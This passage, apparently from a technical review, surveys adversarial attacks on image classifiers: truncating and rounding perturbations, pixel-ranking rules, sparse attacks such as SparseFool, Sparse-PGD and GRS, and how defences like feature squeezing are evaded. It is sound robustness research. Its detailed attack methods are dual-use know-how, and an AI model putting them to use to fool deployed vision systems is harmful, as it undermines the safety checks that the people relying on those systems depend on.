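Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran the experiment under L2 limits. A sign perturbation spreads the allowed L2 change evenly across coordinates, and with the limits they chose, the change per coordinate shrank to 36% of its previous size on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Misclassification dropped significantly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 32% of images even with every sign correct. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly mention no such drop for ImageNet, despite the equal reduction per coordinate. ImageNet images have by far the most coordinates, so theory predicts the attack has the most excess strength there.

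The other coordinates still move by the full ±ε and the perturbation keeps its original L2 and L∞ size, so none of this is truncation. The ranking also uses the gradient, not the size of the changes.

To first order, filling the gaps with noise makes little difference. For an image with 268,203 coordinates and normally distributed gradient entries, the contributions of the random signs nearly cancel, typically leaving about 0.2% of the effect of a full sign step. The model's actual response is less certain. Noise of 13 levels on most coordinates may cause some errors by itself, which would make the surviving signs look more effective than they are. It could also disrupt the pattern those signs form.

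A run with every sign random would measure the first of these effects, and its success rate, instead of zero, should be the baseline for the remaining signs. Niu and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to clean images did little harm, which suggests a low baseline, but they used a different model and perturbations of at most 8 levels.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file truncates its perturbation, because rounding removes every change smaller than half a level. Unlike pure truncation, rounding also alters the larger changes, so changes of 0.6 and 1.4 levels both become 1.

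Rounding can remove much of a dense perturbation. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, compared several attacks on Inception v3. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack twice, with 100 and with 25 iterations per search step, and attribute its relative sparsity to rounding:

| Iterations per search step | L2 size | Pixels changed | Images that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.97 | 78,018 (87%) | 94.8% |
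| 100 | 0.46 | 26,943 (30%) | 100% |

The longer run found a smaller perturbation, so more of its entries fell below half a grey level. The 30% therefore depends on the spacing of the grey levels as well as on the model. A 16-bit file would preserve far more of the changed pixels for the same model and perturbation.

If the attack still worked after losing 70% of its pixels, this would be the best available evidence that a Carlini-Wagner perturbation survives truncation by size. But Dong and colleagues do not say whether they measured success before or after rounding, and the sizes in their table give some reason to doubt that it was after. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that still differs after rounding has changed by at least 1/255, so 26,943 such pixels should give an L2 size of at least 0.64. The table lists 0.46. The sizes may describe the perturbations before rounding, or they may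 use another scale. If the success rates also describe the unrounded images, the 100% success rate is not evidence that the attack survives truncation.

Carlini and Wagner considered how rounding affects an attack's success. They could repair the attacks it damaged by adjusting one pixel value at a time, so rounding had probably removed little of those attacks' strength.

Defenders can also round more coarsely on purpose by reducing an image's bit depth, the number of bits that store each value. This is one part of feature squeezing, a defence that strips detail from an image before classifying it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested this on MNIST digits attacked by PGD with ε = 0.15. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%, still far below the 98.63% on unattacked digits.

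Coarse rounding is a poor substitute for truncation because it acts on the attacked image rather than the perturbation, so whether a change survives depends on the pixel's starting value as well as the size of the change. Rounding to 2 bits leaves four levels: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Raising a black pixel by 0.15 has no effect, since the pixel rounds back to black. Raising a pixel by the same amount from 0.10 to 0.25 does have an effect. The original rounds to 0 and the attacked version to 0.33, so rounding more than doubles the change.

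An attacker who knows about the rounding can also choose changes that cross these midpoints. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues defeated feature squeezing with attacks that took the defence into account. So even if rounding stops an existing perturbation, a new attack may still succeed against the same model.

### Separating concentration from spare strength

How success changes with the fraction of entries retained depends on both how unequally the entries contribute and how much stronger the full perturbation was than it needed to be. The experiments with FGSM at ε = 8 mostly measure this excess strength. To isolate the effect of unequal contributions, an experimenter could scale each perturbation to a fixed multiple of the minimum strength needed to fool the model on that image, such as 1.5 times, before deleting entries.

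With that surplus, the attack would succeed as long as two thirds of its strength survived. For an L2 step, keeping the largest 21% of coordinates would be enough if the gradient entries were normally distributed, or 13% if they followed a Laplace distribution. With random deletion, about 67% of coordinates would have to be kept in both cases. The gap between the two curves would therefore measure how concentrated the first-order effect is in the largest coordinates. Random deletion alone cannot measure this, because a random half of the entries holds about half of the first-order effect, however unequal the entries are.

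Shirian and colleagues cap the largest entries instead of deleting the smallest. They summarise each attack by the tightest cap they tested that preserved 95% of its uncapped success. A similar measure for truncation would be the smallest fraction of entries that must be kept to preserve 95% of the original success rate. This would make attacks comparable, provided they all had the same surplus.

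Such a test would also have to keep the remaining values unchanged, since re-optimising them can make an attack succeed even on badly chosen pixels. *LP-BFGS attack* ranked pixels by attribution score and then computed new values for only the selected pixels. With 1,000 pixels, the success rate was 97.6% for the highest-scoring pixels, 94.7% for random ones and 69.1% for the lowest-scoring. The gaps were larger with fewer pixels. A truncation experiment needs the same controls, but these results cannot show how much of a finished perturbation could be deleted, because the attack computed new values for the pixels it used.

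Re-optimising a dense attack can also make it work with far fewer changed pixels. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed the perturbation from one block of 13 by 13 pixels at a time and recorded how far the scores of the correct class and the target class moved back. They then excluded the least influential blocks, which together accounted for roughly 30% of the effect, and re-optimised the attack on the rest.

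On a ResNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded every time when the number of changed coordinates was cut from 268,117 to 21,103, about 8% of the image. Its L2 size rose only from 0.697 to 0.727. An iterated version of FGSM was cut from 266,031 coordinates to 61,055 and succeeded 96.7% of the time, but its largest change doubled from 0.017 to 0.035, which a fixed L∞ limit would not have allowed.

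## Whether size is the right way to choose which pixels to drop

Truncation assumes that the smallest changes in a perturbation matter least to the attack. Carlini and Wagner tested this assumption while building their L0 attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

### Scoring a pixel by gradient times change

The L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and shrinks that set round by round:

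1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free. If it fails, double the weight c on misclassification and try again.
2. At the attacked image, compute the gradient of f, the other classes' best score minus the target's.
3. Multiply each pixel's change by its gradient. The product estimates how much that pixel has lowered f.
4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
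5. Repeat from the current solution. When no value of c up to a fixed ceiling works, return the last perturbation that succeeded.

The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so the final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible. With a random target class, it changed 16 pixels on average on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel with the smallest change, which is simpler because it needs no gradient. The attack then changed 1.5 times as many pixels. They report this in a footnote and do not say which images or models it covers. Both versions reran the attack after each removal, so changes to the remaining pixels could partly make up for a bad choice. Plain truncation does not rerun the attack, so ranking by size may weaken it more.

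It is a little surprising that the two rules differ, because they give the same order at an exact minimum of the L2 objective. There, each entry of the perturbation is proportional to its gradient, so gradient times change is proportional to the squared change. The rules can differ if the L2 attack stops before the minimum, or if some pixels hit black or white and cannot change further.

Here is an example of the second case. An attack has to lower f by 2.3 points by brightening three grey pixels, and the model is linear:

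| Pixel | Starting value | Drop in f per unit of brightness | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

A has the largest change, but C contributes the most, even though it reached white after a change of only 0.10. Ranking by size freezes C. Turning A and B fully white then lowers f by only 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 2 = 2.25 points, short of the required 2.3, so the attack fails and the procedure returns all three pixels. Ranking by contribution freezes B instead. Raising A by 0.433 and leaving C at white lowers f by 2.3 points, so two pixels are enough. Cases like this should become more common as the set shrinks, because fewer pixels have to make larger changes.

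The released code, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), complicates the comparison. It freezes several pixels per round, up to about 30 when 10,000 pixels differ from the original and up to 3 when 100 do. It also adds up a pixel's colour changes before taking the absolute value, so a pixel whose red rises by 0.1 and whose blue falls by 0.1 scores zero, even if it matters to the attack.

The code takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty on size. It does this once the attack has succeeded, when the misclassification term is flat and adds nothing to the gradient. A pixel's score then seems to depend only on its change and how close it is to black or white. If the 1.5 figure came from this version, it compares two rules that both rely on size, which makes it weaker evidence for using the gradient.

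### Testing each removal on the model

GreedyFool, the attack by Dong and colleagues, ranks pixels by the size of their changes but checks every removal. The first of its two stages, the increasing stage, starts with no changed pixels. In each round it computes the gradient at the current image, adds the unused pixels with the largest gradients, and moves all the chosen pixels along the gradient, up to a limit on how far each may change. It stops when the model misclassifies the image. To keep the changes hard to see, GreedyFool uses a separate network to map how visible a change would be at each pixel, and avoids the most visible 30%.

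The reducing stage then truncates the perturbation one pixel at a time, rescaling what remains. It sets the smallest change among the chosen pixels to zero, rescales the other changes to a series of step sizes, from 1 grey level up to the limit, and tests each version on the model. If any version still fools the model, GreedyFool keeps the one with the smallest step size. Otherwise it restores the change, marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next smallest change.

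On ImageNet, with a limit of 10 grey levels and no visibility map, the reducing stage cut the mean number of changed pixels from 537 to 427 and the median from 188 to 161. With the map, it cut the mean from 607 to 552 and the median from 243.5 to 222.5.

Some of these savings probably come from how the increasing stage adds pixels. At this limit, it adds one pixel in the first round, two in the second, and so on. An attack that has reached 190 pixels added the last 19 in a single round and may have needed only a few of them.

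Dong and colleagues did not compare this order with a random order or one based on gradient times change. Their result shows that removing small changes works when the attacker tests each removal, but not that size is the best way to choose the order. Testing also makes the order less important, because GreedyFool puts back any change whose removal makes the attack fail.

The limit on each change has a much larger effect on the pixel count. These are the medians for the full attack when any wrong class counts as success:

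| Largest change allowed (grey levels) | ImageNet, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 4 |
| 100 | 41 | 8 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 34 |
| 5 | 472 | not reported |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | not reported |

If every pixel were equally useful, an attacker would need four times as many pixels when each can change by at most 2.5 levels as when each can change by up to 10. GreedyFool needed five times as many, presumably because the extra pixels are less useful than the ones it chose first. Tightening the limit from 255 levels to 10, a factor of about 25, increased the number of pixels only eightfold. Few pixels can change by the full 255 levels, since a mid-grey pixel can move by only about 128.

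The sizes of the changes matter even after GreedyFool has chosen the pixels. When Dong and colleagues replaced the gradient with its signs, so that every chosen coordinate moved by the same amount, the mean number of changed pixels rose from 537 to 1,149. To first order this should not happen, because moving every coordinate as far as the limit allows has the largest predicted effect. Perhaps full steps overshoot on coordinates with small gradients. The cosine between the gradient and its signs was 0.75, between the values for normal entries (0.80) and Laplace entries (0.71).

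Dong and colleagues leave out the reducing stage for attacks meant to transfer to other models. These attacks are designed to go past the decision boundary, and the reducing stage would remove the excess strength.

*RPATTACK* (2021), an attack on object detectors, deletes every pixel change smaller than a third of the average whenever progress stalls, then continues optimising. According to the paper, waiting until the end to delete small changes could weaken the attack, because the remaining pixels would not yet have changed enough.

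### When all the changes have the same size

Pixel changes can't be ranked by size when the input is binary. Each pixel is 0 or 1, so an attacker can only flip it, and all flips have the same size. Many spiking neural networks, which pass information between units as pulses, take binary input, such as frames from a camera that records only changes in brightness.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) ranks pixels by finite differences instead. The attack flips one pixel, runs the model, and records how much the loss changes. This is more accurate than a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change rather than a full flip. But it takes one run of the model per pixel, so the attack uses gradients to pick a shortlist and measures finite differences only for those pixels.

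Once the model misclassifies the input, the attack sorts the flipped pixels by their recorded differences. It uses binary search to find how many it can restore, starting with the least influential, while keeping the input misclassified. On 100 inputs from CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, this step cut the mean number of flipped pixels from 568 to 521 and the median from 389.5 to 351.5.

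Binary search needs only a few tests, but it assumes that once restoring pixels breaks the attack, restoring more will not make it work again. Unlike GreedyFool, it cannot skip a necessary pixel and carry on. The recorded differences may also be out of date, because the attack measured them before it had flipped all the other pixels.

### How well the gradient predicts a pixel's worth

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* checks gradient-based rankings against the true effect of adding or removing a pixel. It runs a sparse attack that may change a fixed number of pixels by any amount, and stops it partway on images where it has not yet succeeded. It then tries every single-pixel removal and addition and records how the margin changes.

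The predicted worth of a pixel already in use is its gradient times its change, the quantity Carlini and Wagner describe. For an unused pixel, the prediction assumes that each colour channel moves to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient indicates. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual worth shortly before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

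| Models | Removing a used pixel | Adding a new pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four robust models | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| ImageNet, standard model | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, four models robust to L2 attacks | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, one transformer robust to L∞ attacks | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, four other models robust to L∞ attacks | 0.07 to 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
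| CIFAR-10, standard model | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, two models trained against sparse attacks | −0.15 and −0.14 | −0.24 and −0.17 |

On ImageNet, the gradient is a fairly good guide to which pixels to drop but almost useless for choosing which to add. The curvature bound on the error is the same for dropping and adding, so it does not explain the difference. The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the gradient predicts removals slightly worse than additions for four of the L∞-robust models, and both rankings are partly backwards for the two models trained against sparse attacks.

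These correlations affect how much margin is lost with each dropped pixel. On the robust ImageNet models, following the ranking fairly closely lost 35–37% less margin per dropped pixel than choosing at random, but on the two models trained against sparse attacks, it lost 36% and 52% more.

Adding the highest-ranked new pixels can make the attack worse. On two of the robust ImageNet models, based on the gradient, adding a pixel from the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020 on one model and 0.053 on the other. Adding pixels from the bottom 90% did less harm to the attack, raising the margin by 0.003 on the first model. On two CIFAR-10 models, adding top-ranked pixels helped, but only a fifth to a sixth as much as predicted.

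The earlier first-order calculations are least reliable for the pixels with the largest predicted gains. This matters for the robust ImageNet convolutional networks, where the predicted gains are so unequal that a handful of pixels could account for most of an attack's predicted effect. The gains have a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 250 to 410, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution.

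The error seems to come mostly from curvature within a single pixel's large jump, and interactions between pixels are probably not the main cause. When the attack swapped one pixel for another, the effect closely matched the sum of the effects of removing the first and adding the second separately, with a correlation of at least 0.95 on every model.

### An attack that uses the gradient only for suggestions

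*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bases an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) on these measurements. At each step, GRS proposes swapping some of its changed pixels for new ones. It follows the gradient ranking closely when choosing which pixels to drop and loosely when choosing which to add. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient favours, then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It avoids proposing the same pixels again until it accepts a swap.

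In a test on 500 ImageNet images, with new pixels chosen at random, following the drop ranking instead of dropping pixels at random reduced the share of images that survived the attack from 9.8% to 8.8% on one model and from 9.4% to 8.2% on another. Following the ranking of new pixels too closely weakened the attack, raising the share of surviving images from 7.4% to 13.0% on the first model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the second.

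Checking each swap on the model mattered far more than either ranking. When GRS accepted every swap without checking, 9 to 29 percentage points more images survived the attack.

The usual benchmark for attacks of this kind is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. GRS came within one point of this ensemble or beat it in 17 of 18 main comparisons, and was significantly stronger in eight, using less than half the ensemble's maximum compute. When GRS was limited to changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of an ImageNet image, the standard model still classified 3.3% of images correctly, and the robust models between 4.0% and 26.4%.

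GRS also did better than expected where the gradient is misleading. On one of the two models trained against sparse attacks, 58.0% of images survived GRS, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain this result.

### When size is a fair stand-in for importance

None of these measurements tests size directly, but it would probably be a poor way to choose pixels in an attack like GRS. Such an attack sets each new pixel to an extreme colour, so the size of the change depends mostly on the pixel's original colour. Turning a black pixel white is twice as large a change as turning a mid-grey pixel white, however sensitive the model is to either.

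In a dense L2 attack, size is much more informative. Xu and colleagues compared the L2 size of the perturbation in each block of 13 by 13 pixels with the effect of removing it, using 5,000 attacked ImageNet images and two models. Size and effect correlated more strongly for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and for two attacks that favour sparser changes, than for an iterated version of FGSM, whose changes are nearly all the same size. The correlation was highest for the sparsest of the four. (Xu and colleagues replaced negative effects with a small positive number, so the comparison cannot distinguish useless blocks from ones that worked against the attack.)

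The first-order estimate is also more reliable for small changes. Shrinking one pixel's change from the full range to 8 grey levels divides its predicted effect by about 32, but divides the bound on the curvature error by about 1,000. The poor predictions for new pixels in sparse attacks are therefore weak evidence about how well the estimate works for truncating a faint perturbation, though interactions among many thousands of small changes could still cause errors.

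Ranking by size is therefore best justified for an L2 attack that has nearly converged and has few pixels at black or white. In that case, a pixel's estimated contribution is proportional to the sum of its three squared colour changes, so an attacker should rank pixels by the L2 norm of their colour changes rather than by the largest single change.

If the attacker had to estimate the gradient from a limited number of queries, a large change may be mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues deleted entries from such perturbations, giving more weight to trials in which the attack still worked after a large part of the perturbation was removed. This favours deleting large changes if they turn out to be useless, whereas truncation deletes the small ones. On MNIST, with 4,000 queries, their perturbations had a median L2 size of 1.41, compared with 1.54 when Sign-OPT used all its queries to refine the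 perturbation and deleted nothing.

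## How few pixels an attack needs when it is built to be sparse

An attack built to be sparse can fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on almost every image by changing only ten pixels in each.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

In a linear model with two classes, the smallest set of pixels that changes the prediction is easy to find. The attacker calculates how much each pixel could lower the margin within its valid range, then changes pixels in descending order of that amount until the margin falls below zero. In a neural network, pixels interact, so no single ranking is guaranteed to work. Trying every combination is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) points out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

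An L0 limit also causes problems for PGD, which works best when every point between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Under a limit of one pixel, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) are both allowed, but their midpoint (0.3, 0.3) changes two pixels, so the attack cannot gradually shift the change from one pixel to a better one without breaking the limit.

Finding a small set of pixels that works is much easier than finding the smallest one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. Choosing all 20 at random each time would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only the swaps that help takes about 300 steps on average. Sparse-RS relies on the same principle.

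### Truncating after every step

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduces PGD0, which is PGD with a different projection. After each gradient step, PGD0 keeps the k largest pixel changes and sets the rest to zero.

Take five mid-grey pixels, a limit of k = 2, and a linear model with a margin of 2.4. Brightening the pixels lowers the margin by 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 points per unit, and each step moves a pixel by 0.05 times its gradient:

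| Stage | Perturbation | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient step | (0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05) | 1.70 |
| Projection | (0.20, 0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 1.25 |
| Second gradient step | (0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05) | 2.95 |
| Projection | (0.40, 0.30, 0, 0, 0) | 2.50 |

The attack succeeds with two pixels, whereas a single truncation at the end would have failed. The smallest dense L2 attack on this model is about (0.28, 0.21, 0.14, 0.14, 0.07), and its two largest entries lower the margin by only 1.8 points. Both methods choose the same two pixels, but PGD0 continues the attack after each truncation, so it can adjust those pixels to make up for the missing ones. In a real network, PGD0 also recomputes the gradient at the truncated image, where only k pixels have changed.

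PGD0 has trouble replacing a badly chosen pixel. Suppose the model is curved, and the third pixel's gradient rises to 5 once the first two have changed. That pixel is now the most sensitive, but the next step moves it by only 0.25. The second pixel has already reached 0.30, so the projection resets the third to zero again before the following step. Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 is very likely to get stuck in this kind of local optimum.

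### Other ways to choose the pixels

SparseFool approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface:

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute how steeply the scores change there in each coordinate.
3. Change the steepest coordinate until the image reaches the flat surface. If the coordinate hits the end of its valid range first, leave it there and move on to the next steepest.
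4. If the model still gives the original class, repeat from the new image.

The valid range in step 3 matters a great deal. Modas and colleagues first tried an L1 version of DeepFool that ignored it. This version fooled the classifier VGG-16 on almost all ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19, but clipping the results to valid colours cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping does little harm to a dense attack because few pixels leave the range and each contributes little.

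Sparse-PGD ranks pixels by a learned score instead of by the size of their changes. Every pixel has a score and a proposed colour change, including pixels not in use. At each step the k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and only their changes are applied to the image. An unused pixel keeps its score between steps, so the score can build up until the pixel enters the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

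Zhong and Liu use two versions. One updates the colour changes only for pixels in the mask, which is better for refining a given set of pixels. The other updates the colour changes for all pixels, which is better for finding new ones.

σ-zero replaces the count of changed coordinates with a smooth function. The count itself gives an optimiser nothing to follow, since shrinking a change from 0.10 to 0.09 leaves it the same. One possible substitute adds up δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all coordinates. With σ = 0.0001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.001 as 0.01, with a smooth slope in between. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smoothed count that can apply to coordinates, pixels or groups of pixels.

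The attack in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) resembles truncation more closely, but it changes the values of the entries it keeps. It starts from a dense perturbation, made by an iterated FGSM with ε = 4 levels out of 255, and learns a weight for each coordinate while penalising the number of positive weights. It enlarges a surviving entry of size ε to the distance between the original colour value and the nearer end of the range, so a mid-grey coordinate moves by about 128 levels instead of 4.

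### How many pixels the attacks change

The table puts two older attacks next to two from 2025. SparseFool's figures are medians and the others are means.

| Attack | Images and model | Size of each change | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, 2016 | ImageNet, Inception v3 | full range | 48 pixels | 410 pixels |
| SparseFool, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | full range | 13 pixels | not reported |
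| SparseFool, 2018 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | full range | 115 pixels | not reported |
| GSE, 2025 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | kept small by a penalty | 42 pixels | 86 pixels |
| GSE, 2025 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | kept small by a penalty | 1,629 pixels | 12,014 pixels |
| GSE, 2025 | ImageNet, vision transformer | kept small by a penalty | 941 pixels | 2,667 pixels |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | up to half the range | 44 coordinates | 69 coordinates |
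| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | up to half the range | 57 coordinates | 136 coordinates |

Lin and colleagues say they count pixels, but their percentages are consistent with counting coordinates, and their 44 coordinates could lie in as few as 15 pixels. They also target the least likely class, whereas the other targeted figures are averages over random wrong classes or all wrong classes.

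*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) changes many more pixels because it is designed to find compact groups of pixels that need only faint changes. The attack first lowers the penalty for changing pixels near those it has already changed, which produces clusters. It then fixes which pixels to change and re-optimises their values with a penalty on the L2 norm of the changes.

All these counts are upper bounds on the number of pixels needed, because a better search might find a smaller set. On CIFAR-10, an evolutionary search called the one-pixel attack needed about two pixels per image, while SparseFool needed 13, although Modas and colleagues could run the one-pixel attack on only 100 images. On MNIST, however, SparseFool needed less than a fifth as many pixels as the one-pixel attack.

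It is easier to compare models when the attack has a fixed number of pixels and can change them by any amount. The next table gives the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly under sparse-AutoAttack, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*:

| Model | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.7 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
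| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 44.3 | 23.6 | 6.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 59.7 | 31.3 | 4.7 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 72.9 | 59.2 | 35.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet, standard | – | – | 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks | – | – | 19.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks | – | – | 46.1 | 28.4 | 14.7 |

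Changing 1% of the pixels is enough to fool the standard CIFAR-10 model on nearly every image, and 0.2% is enough for the standard ImageNet model. These pixels need not be the ones that a dense perturbation changes most. Sparse-AutoAttack searches for up to 10,000 steps with each of its three attacks, whereas truncation tests only one set of pixels.

The choice of pixels and colours matters. Modas and colleagues picked random coordinates in ImageNet photographs, as many as SparseFool typically changes, and set each to 0 or 255 at random. This fooled the four models on only 10% to 18% of images. Keeping the largest entries of a dense perturbation would probably work better than choosing at random, but none of these experiments measures how much better.

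### Fewer pixels need larger changes

GreedyFool needed many more pixels when each could change less. For SparseFool, however, letting each value change by more than about 25 levels barely reduced the number of pixels needed on 100 ImageNet images. GreedyFool still needed fewer pixels when the limit rose from 100 to 255 levels, so SparseFool's plateau may come from its flat approximation, which should be less accurate for large changes.

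Zhong and Liu tested the trade-off with adversarial watermarks. The attack could place a fixed shape anywhere in the image and choose the colour changes inside it, up to a limit. The model was an ordinary classifier for ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, and it classified 83.0% of the test images correctly without an attack. Under sparse-AutoAttack, its accuracy was:

| Shape | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels | 64 levels |
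|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 208 pixels | 44.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Letter A, 1,747 pixels | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The circle at 64 levels and the letter at 8 levels allow almost the same total change, since 208 × 64 is about 13,300 and 1,747 × 8 is about 14,000. If every pixel were equally sensitive, a first-order estimate would predict about the same effect for both, but the letter was the stronger attack. The letter spans a larger area and so may cover more of the object, while the circle confines the large changes to one small spot. Accuracy fell to zero when sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels by any amount.

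Large changes also make an attack easier to detect. *USAD* (2026) tested statistical detectors on Sparse-PGD perturbations of 10 to 100 pixels, and two of the detectors caught almost all the attacks.

### Why one attack is not enough to test a defence

Zhong and Liu changed up to 20 pixels per image to attack CIFAR-10 models trained on different kinds of adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the result from the stronger of the two versions on each model.

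| Attack used in training | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 25.2 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| L2 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L1 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD0 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The model trained against PGD0 looks fairly robust when tested only with PGD0, which fails on 56% of images. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, only 2.4% survive. The model had mostly learned to withstand PGD0, whose search is weak. The two models trained against Sparse-PGD have a milder form of the same problem. Their gradients mislead Sparse-PGD, so Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, breaks many more images than Sparse-PGD does.

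However, Sparse-PGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on the L2 and L1 models, where the gradient is more useful. Researchers adopted the ensemble as their standard test because it covers the cases where each attack is stronger, although GRS, a single attack, now roughly matches it.

Training a model against dense attacks helps only a little against sparse ones. Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool needed to change 2.44% of the pixels on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks, about 25 pixels, compared with 13 on a model without this training. But training against L2 attacks hindered GSE much more. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained this way, GSE changed 14,246 pixels on average, 28% of the image, and failed on 1.5% of images. GSE is designed to keep its changes small in L2 norm, and this training makes it harder to fool the model with such changes. Other sparse attacks can use the full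 colour range.

The two models trained against Sparse-PGD do best by a wide margin. The stronger one, sTRADES, adds a term to the training loss that keeps the model's predictions on clean and attacked images close. It classified 89.8% of images correctly when they were clean and 61.7% under attack. Training requires a new attack for every batch of images, and Sparse-PGD suits this because it works in 20 steps, while Sparse-RS is very weak with so few. On traffic signs, a similarly trained model classified 85.4% of images correctly when the attack could change 600 pixels, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary model.

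This protection is much weaker against other arrangements of pixels. When the attack could change one 5-by-5 block of pixels, the accuracy of sTRADES fell to 26.7%, while a model trained on such blocks kept 55.9%.

### One sparse pattern for many images

A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so it has to change the same pixels in every image. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) builds sparse universal perturbations from 256 ImageNet images by searching for the pattern that most disturbs one of the model's hidden layers.

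For a small perturbation δ, the layer's output changes by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input. Power iteration finds the pattern that J amplifies most. It starts with a random pattern and repeatedly multiplies it by J, then by the transpose of J, and rescales the result. The truncated version keeps only the k largest entries in each round and gradually lowers k to its final value.

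With 5% of the pixels changed, the fooling rate, meaning the share of images whose predicted class changed, was:

| Model | Sparse pattern, 5% of pixels | Dense pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| Inception v3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
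| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

For six of the nine models, the attack changed the prediction on more than half of the images. The fooling rate includes images that the model had misclassified before the attack. ViT's rate drops to 46.8% on the images it had classified correctly.

The sparse patterns did better because they could use the full colour range, rather than because they were sparse. The dense patterns could change each value by only 10 levels, about a twenty-fifth as much. The truncated attack could match the dense one with fewer than 5% of the pixels, and on four of the convolutional networks it needed only 0.27% to 0.56%. At those fractions, the sparse pattern's L2 size (before clipping to valid colours) is 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the dense pattern, although its total change is only 7% to 14% as large.

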